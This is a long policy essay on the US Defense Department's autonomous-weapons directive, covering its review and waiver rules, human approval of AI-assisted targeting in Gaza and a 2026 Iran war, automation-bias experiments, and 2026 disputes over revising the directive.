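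After a weapon's first operational tests, the department collects data on the system and tests later changes to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. Testers look in particular for new "operating states", meaning the system's status at a given moment, such as tracking targets with the launcher on standby. Each new state needs its own tests. If an update changes how the system moves between states, the department may have to repeat operational tests of the whole weapon. The F/A-18 shootdown in 2003 followed a change of state from standby to ready.

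The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) applies the same rule to machine learning, so the department has to test a weapon again if learning changes its operating state. This makes it difficult to field a weapon that keeps learning during a war, since its behaviour could change faster than anyone could test it. The department could instead collect data from the field, retrain the software, test the new version and install it. The directive encourages this by requiring proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly.

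Larger changes need a new senior review, again at both stages. This applies when the algorithms, mission, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially from those of the approved version that the approval no longer covers them. Scharre considers this requirement one of the more consequential additions. If the Army wanted its drone to hunt lorries as well as tanks, or to work in a city after testing it in open country, it would probably have to go back to the three officials.

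The directive does not define "substantially", and software changes often. A contractor might issue forty small updates in a year. But the directive's comparison is between the modified weapon and the one that officials approved, so the forty updates count together. Someone has to keep making that comparison, and the service that owns the weapon has little incentive to conclude that it needs another review.

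Officials also have to monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, the data it receives and how people use it. This may be the most useful requirement for the tank-hunting drone, because something like a closed motorway can multiply its mistakes even though the drone itself has not changed.

Commanders must use a weapon only as officials approved it, or within its exemption. This makes the review's limits binding in the field, but those limits are only as precise as the approval. If the officials approved the drone for "limited periods" and gave no number of hours, a commander who releases it for ten can argue that ten hours is a limited period.

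### The waiver

In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary can waive the whole senior review. Scharre calls this an "escape clause". Under the Department of Defense's 2012 text, the three reviewing officials had to request a waiver together. The new text replaces "and" with "or", so the Vice Chairman or any of the three Under Secretaries can request one alone. Setting the review aside now takes two people, including the Deputy Secretary, instead of four. The clause doesn't prevent an official from requesting a waiver after a colleague has refused to approve the weapon.

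The 2023 waiver may also be broader than the 2012 one, which could not remove the requirement for a legal review. The 2023 clause has no such exception. The services must still review the legality of every weapon under a separate paragraph that the waiver does not cover, but the Deputy Secretary can waive the extra step in which senior officials confirm that this review is complete.

Some kind of waiver is reasonable. If an enemy began destroying American bases with a new kind of drone, a defence that was 95% tested might save more lives than a fully tested one that arrived a year later. But the directive doesn't define urgent military need or limit how long a waiver lasts, and people are most likely to overlook a fault when the need is urgent.

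The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* has since added some protection. It requires the Secretary to tell the defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, explain the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. The rule also applies to any directive that replaces this one. It does not let the committees stop a waiver, and the weapon may already be in use by the time they hear of one.

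### No definition, no number

The directive still does not define "appropriate". Of the people who worked on the revision, Horowitz comes closest to defining it. His 2025 article describes appropriate human judgment as an informed human decision before the use of force. He illustrates this with several weapons, most of them imaginary.

One is a missile that a pilot fires where jamming makes communication impossible. It switches on its seeker, looks for a target with computer vision and attacks, and nobody can recall it. Horowitz thinks the commander's decision to authorise force and the pilot's decision to launch provide enough human judgment. Another is a future uncrewed fighter with permission to shoot down enemy bombers in a war zone. Nobody launches each missile, so the judgment comes from the commander who authorised the mission. Horowitz expects an autonomous tank to need much more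 oversight, because it would meet many different situations and targets. His rule of thumb is that autonomy is easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield.

The examples are helpful, and they show how little human involvement the standard can require. For the uncrewed fighter, one decision could cover many attacks over a whole mission. Most supporters of meaningful human control would want at least a new decision for each group of bombers.

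The directive also sets no numerical limit on errors, requiring only that they fall to "acceptable levels". It makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, which Scharre expects to help answer how safe an autonomous weapon must be. A threshold would have to cover more than the accuracy of target recognition, because the same error rate can lead to far more mistakes in a large release than in a small one. A useful threshold would limit expected mistakes per mission, or at least come with limits on area and time.

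### What the public knows about reviews since 2023

The directive does not require the department to publish the results of its reviews, and officials have revealed almost nothing. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed a review. In January 2023, campaigners asked at a briefing whether any weapon had gone through the old process, and an official declined to discuss individual systems. Officials gave DefenseScoop similar answers for months that year without saying why. In August, an official told DefenseScoop that reviews had begun but could not give details because the information was "not unclassified". In December 2024, DefenseScoop (2024) still described officials as tight-lipped about which weapons had been reviewed and with what result.

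Some secrecy is sensible. If the department published the conditions in which a weapon misidentifies targets, an enemy could create those conditions. But an enemy would probably gain little from knowing only, for example, that the department had reviewed six weapons and refused one. Outsiders could at least learn from such totals whether the officials ever refuse anything.

The U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, now requires the Secretary to send the defence committees yearly lists of the lethal autonomous weapons that officials have approved, are reviewing or have refused, and of those with waivers. The first report was due by the end of 2025 and had to cover all relevant earlier periods, so it should show whether anyone used the review or the waiver in the directive's first decade. The reports must be unclassified but may have a classified annex, and the law does not require anyone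 to publish them. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons or already had them.

The silence became more noticeable when Hicks launched the Replicator programme in August 2023 to field thousands of "attritable" drones, meaning ones cheap enough to lose, within two years. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, quotes her as seeking platforms that are "small, smart, cheap, and many" and reports that the programme was meant to keep pace with China. A Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell him whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon.

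In August 2024 Hicks announced that military units were operating the first systems in several regions of the world, according to Defense Daily's *First Units Using Initial Replicator Systems Now* (2024). The Department of Defense's September 2024 memorandum *Replicator 2 Direction and Execution* describes the original programme as on track with its plan for summer 2025.

None of this shows how many of the drones choose their own targets. Hicks said that Replicator's systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, which is plausible. A drone that flies itself may be unarmed, which puts it outside the directive, or it may attack only targets that an operator has selected, which makes it semi-autonomous. Many of the systems probably belonged to one of these groups. Any that selected their own targets would have needed an exemption, two approvals or a waiver, and outsiders cannot tell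 which they had.

### Critics and drafters on the new wording

Critics and supporters mostly agree that the revision makes it easier to get an autonomous weapon approved. Klare (2023), writing for the Arms Control Association, says the text seems designed to bring such weapons into the arsenal, and he told Breaking Defense that it gives project managers a "green light" because they now know what they have to do. Scharre welcomes the change as "putting in place the mechanics" of a review that the old text never explained. They disagree mainly about whether the military should build these weapons.

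In its close reading of the changes in wording, Human Rights Watch's best-known observation is that "human operator" became "operator". The glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change is less alarming than it sounds. Human Rights Watch points this out itself and did not press the matter. Scharre makes the same point and jokes that there is "no need to worry about bots controlling bots".

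Human Rights Watch's objection to dropping the word "control" is more serious. It prefers "control" because the word covers both the mental decision and the physical ability to act on it. The old text referred several times to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", while the new one refers to unauthorised parties interfering with the system. A Pentagon official explained that people had been asking what "control" meant and how it differed from "judgment". The deleted phrases were about hackers, though, so removing them did not reduce the operator's control. The new text also still requires "operator control" over the choice of targets in semi-autonomous weapons. The change fits the American campaign against the word in Geneva, but it does not seem to have weakened any rule.

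The definition of an unintended engagement also changed. It used to refer to force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that nobody meant to target, and now refers to force "against" them. Human Rights Watch worries that this leaves out harm to things the weapon did not aim at, such as civilian infrastructure near a target. The official replied that the change was meant to broaden the term. The criticism of that phrase is reasonable, but the rest of the definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage, which would cover much of the harm that worries the organisation.

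Human Rights Watch has a stronger case when it says the revision weakened the testing requirement. The 2012 text required measures that would "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the new one requires "sufficient confidence". Scharre agrees that this is weaker. The new wording is also more realistic, since no amount of testing can guarantee how a weapon will behave in a war. But "sufficient" raises the same difficulty as "appropriate", because someone has to decide how much is enough and the text does not set a minimum.

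The deepest disagreement, which has little to do with the revision, is over whether to ban some autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch wants to ban those that target people and those that operate without meaningful human control. The directive bans neither, and with a waiver the department could skip senior review and field a weapon that targets people. In his 2025 article, which was not a reply to Human Rights Watch, Horowitz confirms that the directive prohibits no type of weapon. He adds that it is much easier to imagine proving that software can recognise ships or aircraft than proving that it can tell whether a particular person is a combatant.

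That is a good reason to expect reviewers to refuse such a weapon today. It is a weaker assurance for the future, because the technology could change and so could the three or four officials who decide. A ban would still apply if those officials were under pressure to approve the weapon, or if the software became better than soldiers at recognising civilians. Whether the second case counts for or against a ban depends largely on how much weight one gives to the argument from dignity.

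Human Rights Watch also asks the department to limit its use of waivers and be open about its reviews, neither of which would require changing the standard. Horowitz also has reason to want some openness. He argues that the reviews can increase soldiers' trust in autonomous weapons and that the directive can serve as a model for other countries. Both are harder to achieve if nobody outside the Pentagon knows whether a weapon has ever failed a review.

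## What human approval of each strike has achieved in practice, 2023 to 2026

Supporters of meaningful human control mostly want a person to make an informed decision about each attack. Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran have both kept people in that role while using decision-support systems, software that proposes or ranks targets but does not release weapons. Public evidence on how well those people judged is patchy, and much of it comes from anonymous officials. It suggests that people approving strikes can miss serious mistakes, either because they barely review the target or because they rely on the same bad information as everyone earlier in the process.

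### Twenty seconds for each name

The best-known account of such approval is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war told Abraham about Lavender, a program that marked tens of thousands of people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The officers said that early in the war the army gave them sweeping approval to adopt the program's lists, without requiring them to check why the software had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence behind the choice.

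One officer said people often served only as a "rubber stamp" (reproduced in Longreads, 2024). The officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, checking only that the target was male. The investigation also reported that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time.

The Israeli military disputes this account. According to an opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI, but said that the output is only advisory and that people still make the key decisions. This does not fully answer the officers, because someone who glances at a name for 20 seconds and then authorises a bombing has still made the decision, with the software only advising. The two sides mainly disagree about whether officers used any judgment when they decided.

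The 20-second figure is also disputed. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) call the reports that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect" in *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of how future Army officers respond to AI advice. Citing The Washington Post, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted under their rules of engagement. But they say so in a footnote and leave the wider controversy aside, which is weak grounds for dismissing the accounts of people who used the software. Still, the 20-second figure is one officer's description of a personal habit and may not have been typical of the army.

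If both reported figures are right, one officer could review 1,000 names in under six hours, and about 100 of them would be wrong. Checking that each target is male would remove only the women and girls among those 100. Spending two minutes on each name would catch no more errors unless the officer had evidence that could show a particular man was not a fighter.

### A thousand strikes in a day

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior American officials said they relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that Maven grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017, and that the data company Palantir has been its main industry partner since Google withdrew.

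Maven combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports in one program. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that staff can plan a strike in it by clicking and dragging, which turns hours or days of work into minutes. Maven can suggest targets and help rank the options for hitting them, and it uses large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, to scan and summarise documents. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told a House committee that good image recognition had not been enough while analysts were "swiveling between eight disconnected screens". He considered the real breakthrough to be building the technology around how people make decisions.

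Before the war, an Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people for work that had taken a comparable targeting cell more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite. This saves labour, but it also leaves far fewer people who might notice that something is wrong.

American forces reportedly carried out 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Reviewers could have had longer than that for each target, because many people work in parallel and planners choose many targets long in advance. But no single senior officer could have thought carefully about each attack that day.

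On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of strike decisions. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports their concern that AI is taking a larger part in identifying and recommending targets, leaving people less time to intervene. Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, had raised a similar worry in March, when he told Albergotti there would be a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review". These warnings are plausible, but the number of strikes per day cannot show whether reviewers missed anything they would have caught at a slower pace.

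### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reported death tolls range from about 150 to 175, and Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) puts the number of children killed at 123.

American forces almost certainly carried out the strike. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that military investigators had reached that preliminary conclusion, and that satellite images and verified videos supported it. The head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. But as of late September the military had not formally acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg.

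There is also good evidence that the underlying mistake was in American databases, which still listed the school's site as a military facility. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the building had once been inside the base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis that found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website and was active on social media.

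People had several chances to correct this. Former officials told Albergotti that a site of this kind would normally be on a target list that Central Command has built up over decades and military lawyers scrutinise. They said the target would also have been reviewed again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. They were describing the usual procedure, so some of these steps may not have taken place. According to press reports cited in a letter from Senator Kaine's office, an analyst had raised concerns about the site as early as 2019, yet the military kept revalidating it as a target. The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation describes an analyst's note that had no effect and databases that were not properly connected.

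Adding reviewers helps much less when they all use the same information. If three reviewers each catch 90% of errors and work from separate sources, about one error in 1,000 gets past all of them. If all three read the same outdated record, they are likely to make the same mistake. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had a similar problem.

A supporter of meaningful human control could fairly object that this approval was never meaningful. Article 36 had asked from the start that people know why a specific object is a proposed target, and anyone who thought the school was a barracks did not know that. But the approver cannot meet this requirement alone, because it also depends on people keeping databases up to date, often years before anyone plans a strike.

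### What AI had to do with it

The early speculation went well beyond the evidence. One report quoted a programmer who said the Pentagon had built a "Claude-based system" into many of its core decisions. But according to Defense One (2026), Claude is one part of the larger Maven system at Central Command. The New York Times reported that Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. Officials told the newspaper that the mistake was probably an ordinary human error and unlikely to be the result of new technology.

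Albergotti's sources also blamed human analysts, who they said had missed changes in the satellite images and publicly available information about the school, or had failed to add it to the database. Albergotti speculates that AI would probably not have made this error, because even an internet search could have revealed the school. But in 2024 figures that Livingstone cites, Maven was about 60% accurate at recognising objects, against 84% for human analysts.

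In September, however, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review said outdated images, flawed intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed to the strike. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, repeats Bloomberg's report, but its headline overstates the claim, because AI was one of several causes. The officials' main complaint seems to have been that people trusted AI with work that analysts used to do.

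It is therefore well established that Maven had a large role in the campaign and that the record for the school was wrong. It is still unclear whether Maven proposed or prioritised the school, and whether more careful human checking would have spared it. The review might answer these questions, but in October Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections.

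Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) suggests how both accounts could be right. AI can make bad intelligence more dangerous without having created it, by changing the conditions in which people make judgments. If a planner can turn an entry on an old list into a strike within minutes, colleagues have fewer chances to ask when anyone last checked it. This concern is reasonable for the campaign as a whole but less convincing for the school, because the error had already gone uncorrected for years without any time pressure.

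Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. The military has also tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. These are mostly repairs to the system, which makes sense given what went wrong. However, Maven still cannot correct the official databases itself, and some defence officials fear that old information could lead to another such strike.

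### How often people follow bad advice

Reporters can seldom find out what a person would have decided without the software, but experiments can get closer. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in an academic journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

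Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. How likely they were to do so after advice from an AI depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. The estimated probability was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for those with a moderate amount and fell to 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people more willing to defer to it. Participants also deferred more in the harder rounds.

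These figures show how often people changed their minds, including from a wrong answer to a right one, so they don't measure how often the advice misled people. The participants were also poor at the task. With no time limit, they got about 53% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have got them 50%. Taking advice may be sensible for someone that unsure.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Samotin works there, and Horowitz's Pentagon office rewrote the directive. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. This time they looked at whether participants followed wrong advice, and counted only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft for themselves.

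| | West Point cadets | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the most relevant to someone who approves strikes. Even the cadets, who had a picture of the target in front of them, followed about one in twelve of the wrong recommendations.

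Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as a sign that both groups distrusted good advice, though they acknowledge that people may have had other reasons not to switch. The figure probably overstates how often people rejected correct advice, because it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds and received AI advice in 44% of them, there would be about 519 trials with advice, close to the 516 that Kahn and colleagues analysed. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

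Still, people sometimes reject a machine that is right. The paper gives the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress.

The results are encouraging about military training, but they don't prove that training made the difference. The cadets volunteered, and they answered three years after the comparison group, when AI was more familiar. They were also better at the task from the start, although the gap between the groups remained after adjustment for this and for knowledge of AI. Cadets are not experienced targeting officers, and a 12-minute survey for a little course credit is very different from war.

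The experiment tested whether people accept a wrong recommendation, but not whether they fail to act when the software raises no alarm. The second kind of mistake may matter more, and it is closer to what seems to have happened with the school. An earlier review, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people make more over-reliance errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. If this holds for targeting, better software would make fewer mistakes, but reviewers would miss a larger share of them.

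In the same study, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been through extensive testing as when testing was still under way, while this made almost no difference to the comparison group. An approver who knows how well a system did in tests, and in what conditions, may therefore have a better idea of when to trust it. If so, per-action approval would work better when combined with good system-level control.

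### A platoon leader with good information

People make such mistakes without software too. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes one of his own from August 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. They were 20 hours into a firefight, and intercepted radio traffic indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and getting closer. His snipers, who had high-power scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight.

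Ramos was there in person, trusted his men and had several reports that agreed. The agreement may have been weaker evidence than it seemed, because exhausted soldiers who have just heard that the enemy is closing in are more likely to see an enemy. He thinks AI might have helped that day by comparing the feeds and flagging contradictions.

He nevertheless concludes that a person must make the decision to kill in close ground combat. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to cause mistakes. But a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and he argues that telling these apart takes an understanding of intention and context that AI does not have.

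Ramos's story is stronger evidence about responsibility than about accuracy. Human judgment did not prevent the shooting, but Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. A commander who had released an autonomous weapon onto that ridge might have found it harder to say that sincerely. The story is one officer's memory of one mistake, so we can't tell from it whether a machine would have done better or much worse.

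### The earlier decisions went wrong too

None of these failures shows that system-level control works. A weak second check only means that the first one has to be better.

The earlier decisions were part of the problem in both wars. The whole organisation has to keep a target list accurate, long before anyone approves a strike, and the American military failed to do this for years. In Gaza, someone in authority had to decide how confident the software must be about a person and how much checking officers had to do. Those decisions mattered most if Kahn and colleagues are right about Lavender. If Abraham's sources are right, the army made them badly and then relied on a 20-second check to compensate.

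Flawed approval may also be worth keeping. A reviewer who catches only half of the mistaken targets still spares the people at those targets. The cases that become public are mostly failures, since a reviewer who notices a school and removes it from the list rarely makes the news. A fair test would compare the same software, in similar conditions, with and without a person approving each target. The accounts from Gaza and Iran don't include such a comparison.

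### Software that fires nothing

The American senior review would not have covered Lavender or Maven, because it applies to weapons and neither program releases one. The missile fired afterward is also exempt, because a person has selected its target, which makes it semi-autonomous at most.

Suppose engineers take the recognition software out of the Army's imagined tank-hunting drone and install it at a headquarters. It marks supposed tanks on a screen, an officer clicks to approve each one, and a missile flies to the coordinates. Oddly, this version needs neither of the two senior reviews that the drone needed, even if it mistakes just as many tractors for tanks and the officer approves everything. It might also do more damage, because a headquarters can direct far more missiles than one drone can carry.

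An officer who must approve each strike can refuse, which is a reason to treat software that suggests targets differently from software that chooses them. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI controlling it. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. But if officers stop looking closely and approve nearly every suggestion, the software in effect chooses the targets, even though its code hasn't changed.

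The law of war and the department's AI principles still apply to such systems, but senior officials are not required to examine the evidence before anyone uses the software in a war. NOTUS points out that the directive does not set out testing procedures for such AI tools. A defence official told the same outlet that, under Directive 3000.09, "a human operator has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require this, and having people in the loop did not prevent the strike on the school in Minab.

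The gap may widen. Just Security observes that AI in the Iran war was already automating or advising on steps before and after a weapon fires, and that future autonomy may lie mainly in a network connecting many platforms. It is also unclear how the directive would classify "agentic warfare", Scale AI's term for AI systems that plan and carry out several steps in a row. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* examines safeguards that members of Congress have proposed for military AI.

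The department could close much of the gap by asking the review's existing questions about any software that proposes targets: how it performed in realistic tests, whether its users understand its limits, and who is watching for changes in the data it receives. It could also set operating limits, such as barring a strike on any fixed target unless someone has compared recent images of the site with older ones and searched public records for civilian use. Reviewers who had done this for the Minab strike would have had a good chance of finding the school.

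## The dispute over the standard in Washington, 2026

The department had a chance in 2026 to bring such software under the directive. On 5 June President Trump signed the memorandum NSPM-11, which gave the Secretary 90 days to update the directive, so a new text was due by 3 September. There is no public sign that the department has issued one. In August its official list still carried the 2023 version. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026), an essay about speeding up weapons reviews published on 23 September, described the existing senior review as current and mentioned no replacement.

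This evidence isn't conclusive, because the department could have finished a new text without publishing it, and NSPM-11 also calls for a classified annex. Some members of Congress would probably know if it had, since the law requires the department to notify Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2023 text remains the latest public version, and the arguments of 2026 were about what a contract, a new directive or a statute should add to it.

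### "Any lawful use"

In January, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum encouraging every part of the military to become an "AI-first" fighting force, NOTUS reported. On 9 January he also ordered a new policy that would require companies supplying AI models to let the military put them to "any lawful use", according to Liang's (2026) Arms Control Association article, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

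The Pentagon wanted to change its contract with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, to remove safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance within the United States. Anthropic refused, and in February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

Anthropic's condition on weapons was stricter than American policy. The directive lets the department field a weapon that selects its own targets if senior officials approve it or an exemption applies. Anthropic's condition would have kept its models out of fully autonomous weapons even if officials had approved the weapons. It probably would not have affected the reported use of Claude in the Iran war, where people still selected the targets.

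The Pentagon's condition, "any lawful use", was by contrast looser than its own policy. The directive is an internal order, so an attack could comply with the law of war and every statute even if the weapon had not been through a review that the directive requires. The department would still have to follow the directive while it was in force, but the Secretary can rewrite it, and a supplier that had accepted the Pentagon's condition would have no say in the change.

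The department has a good argument against letting suppliers set such limits. Elected officials and the commanders under them, not companies, are accountable for how the country fights. A limit in one company's contract also does not stop the military from buying another model for the same weapon. But a company may know better than the military where its model is unreliable, and the Secretary cannot rewrite a contract on his own, as he can rewrite a directive.

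### What NSPM-11 asks for

Several parts of NSPM-11 read like a response to this dispute, although the memorandum does not name Anthropic. The White House blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". Agencies must now ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Where the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions of up to a year.

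A single paragraph deals with Directive 3000.09. The update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it must fit four general policies: adopting AI faster, adapting commercial technology, making sure systems are reliable and controllable, and keeping people accountable.

The memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment". It uses "appropriate human oversight" once, in a complaint that America's competitors show little regard for it. Its accountability policy holds commanders responsible for preventing censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and for protecting civil liberties, but does not mention strikes. The update may still keep the American standard, since a president can order a revision without repeating the parts that should stay. But the people drafting it have no instruction from the president to keep the phrase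 "human judgment".

The memorandum does give the drafters a definition of controllability, which requires that people be able to watch how a system works and what results from it, and to "take corrective action as needed". This is weaker than the 2023 directive, which requires that the operator of an operator-supervised weapon be able to step in before unacceptable damage occurs. A supervisor who watched the Army's imagined tank-hunting drone destroy three tractors and then recalled it would have monitored the outcomes and taken corrective action. If the drafters replaced the directive's wording with the memorandum's definition, a weapon could pass even though its operators could stop it only after the first mistakes.

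The definition of robustness is more demanding. A robust system must maintain its performance in a variety of circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Few weapons could fully meet that definition. The directive is more practical, since it approves a weapon for particular conditions and limits commanders to using it in those conditions.

The deadlines are also in an odd order. The memorandum gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. The directive was due a month earlier, so if everyone had kept to the schedule, the department would have revised its rules on testing autonomous weapons before those methods were ready.

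### Faster reviews and wider definitions

The most contentious instruction is probably the one to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Opponents worry that it will reduce testing. Nathan Wood and Jesse Hamilton doubt that cutting bureaucracy would end the delays. The military has good reason to keep retraining a model on new data from a war, but testing each version can take longer than the supplier needs to build the next one. If a supplier releases a version every two weeks and testing takes six, the version that passes is already three versions old. Skipping the tests would be unsafe because small changes to the training data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to understand.

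Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that most problems surface during development and the formal reviews go faster. This could work well for a company that wants to find its mistakes early. But the advisers would add no oversight, and the company would decide when to consult them, so it could choose not to ask about the feature most likely to fail. The proposal would be safe only if the senior review stayed as strict as before, and Wood and Hamilton do argue against curtailing it.

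Other analysts wanted the update to cover more. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when and what to strike, as well as the drone or missile that delivers the force. In July, Just Security called for a more modest update that would largely keep the existing definitions.

The CSIS proposal would bring some targeting software under the senior review for the first time, but its effect would depend on the word "decides". Software that ranks targets for an officer to approve does not formally decide anything, so a program like Lavender or Maven might fall outside the definition even if the officer approves almost every target. To include such programs, the drafters would have to cover software that recommends targets, and find a way to do so without requiring three senior officials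 to approve every mapping tool in the Pentagon.

### Gallego's questions

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite. He asked six questions, mostly about the safety of American troops, their allies and civilians in the countries that host them. He did not ask for a ban or for a person to approve each strike.

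Gallego's most original concern is that an enemy has an incentive to trick a hastily fielded American autonomous weapon into killing civilians in a country that lets US forces operate there. The United States can fight far from home because other countries let it station troops on their territory and fly over it, and a government might withdraw that permission after such an accident. He asked whether the department had studied this possibility and whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory.

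The letter gives no evidence that any enemy plans to do this. But the scenario requires no new technology, since a decoy that makes a lorry look like a tank might be enough. It also gives the Pentagon a selfish reason to test thoroughly, which may persuade people unmoved by the legal and moral arguments for human control.

Gallego also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by the recommendations of decision-support systems. The 2023 directive does not require senior review of those systems, so a full answer would have had to say whether the department intended to add that requirement. He asked for replies by 26 June. NOTUS reported later in June that he had not yet received any.

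His worry about the 90-day deadline is reasonable but easy to overstate. Ninety days is long enough to clarify a few definitions but very short for deciding how much testing a new kind of weapon needs, particularly before the standard testing methods exist. The annual reviews would let the department correct a bad rule, though by then it might have fielded weapons under that rule.

Gallego made a different argument to NOTUS, that taking people out of decisions to kill makes killing easier and so makes it easier to go to war. This argument would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. The directive can't address it, because the directive governs how the military builds and uses its weapons, not whether the country goes to war.

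### A human "always in the loop"

The Pentagon's public reassurance in June made the disagreement harder to follow. A defence official told NOTUS that department policies included "ensuring a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and attributed the same principle to Directive 3000.09. Yet the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by ...", and sets out how the department can approve such a weapon.

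The official may have used "in the loop" loosely. Someone has to authorise a mission and switch the weapon on, and if that is enough, a person is in the loop even when a drone spends the next nine hours choosing its own targets. "Critical operational decisions" could likewise mean only the decision to launch, not the choice of each target. But most people will take "in the loop" to mean that someone approves the strike, and the Congressional Research Service uses it that way when it matches the phrase to semi-autonomous weapons.

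The statement might also describe what the military has done rather than what its policy requires, since the official said that an operator "has always been" in the loop. That would still be doubtful, because the Patriot in automatic mode fires unless someone stops it, which puts its crew on the loop at most.

A simpler explanation is that the official repeated an old mistake. Colonel Pelini and General Murray described the policy in much the same way in 2021, two years after a department spokesperson advised a reporter not to. The phrase is short and reassuring, while the correct account takes a paragraph and is likely to alarm people. The statement doesn't show which explanation is right, and more than one may be.

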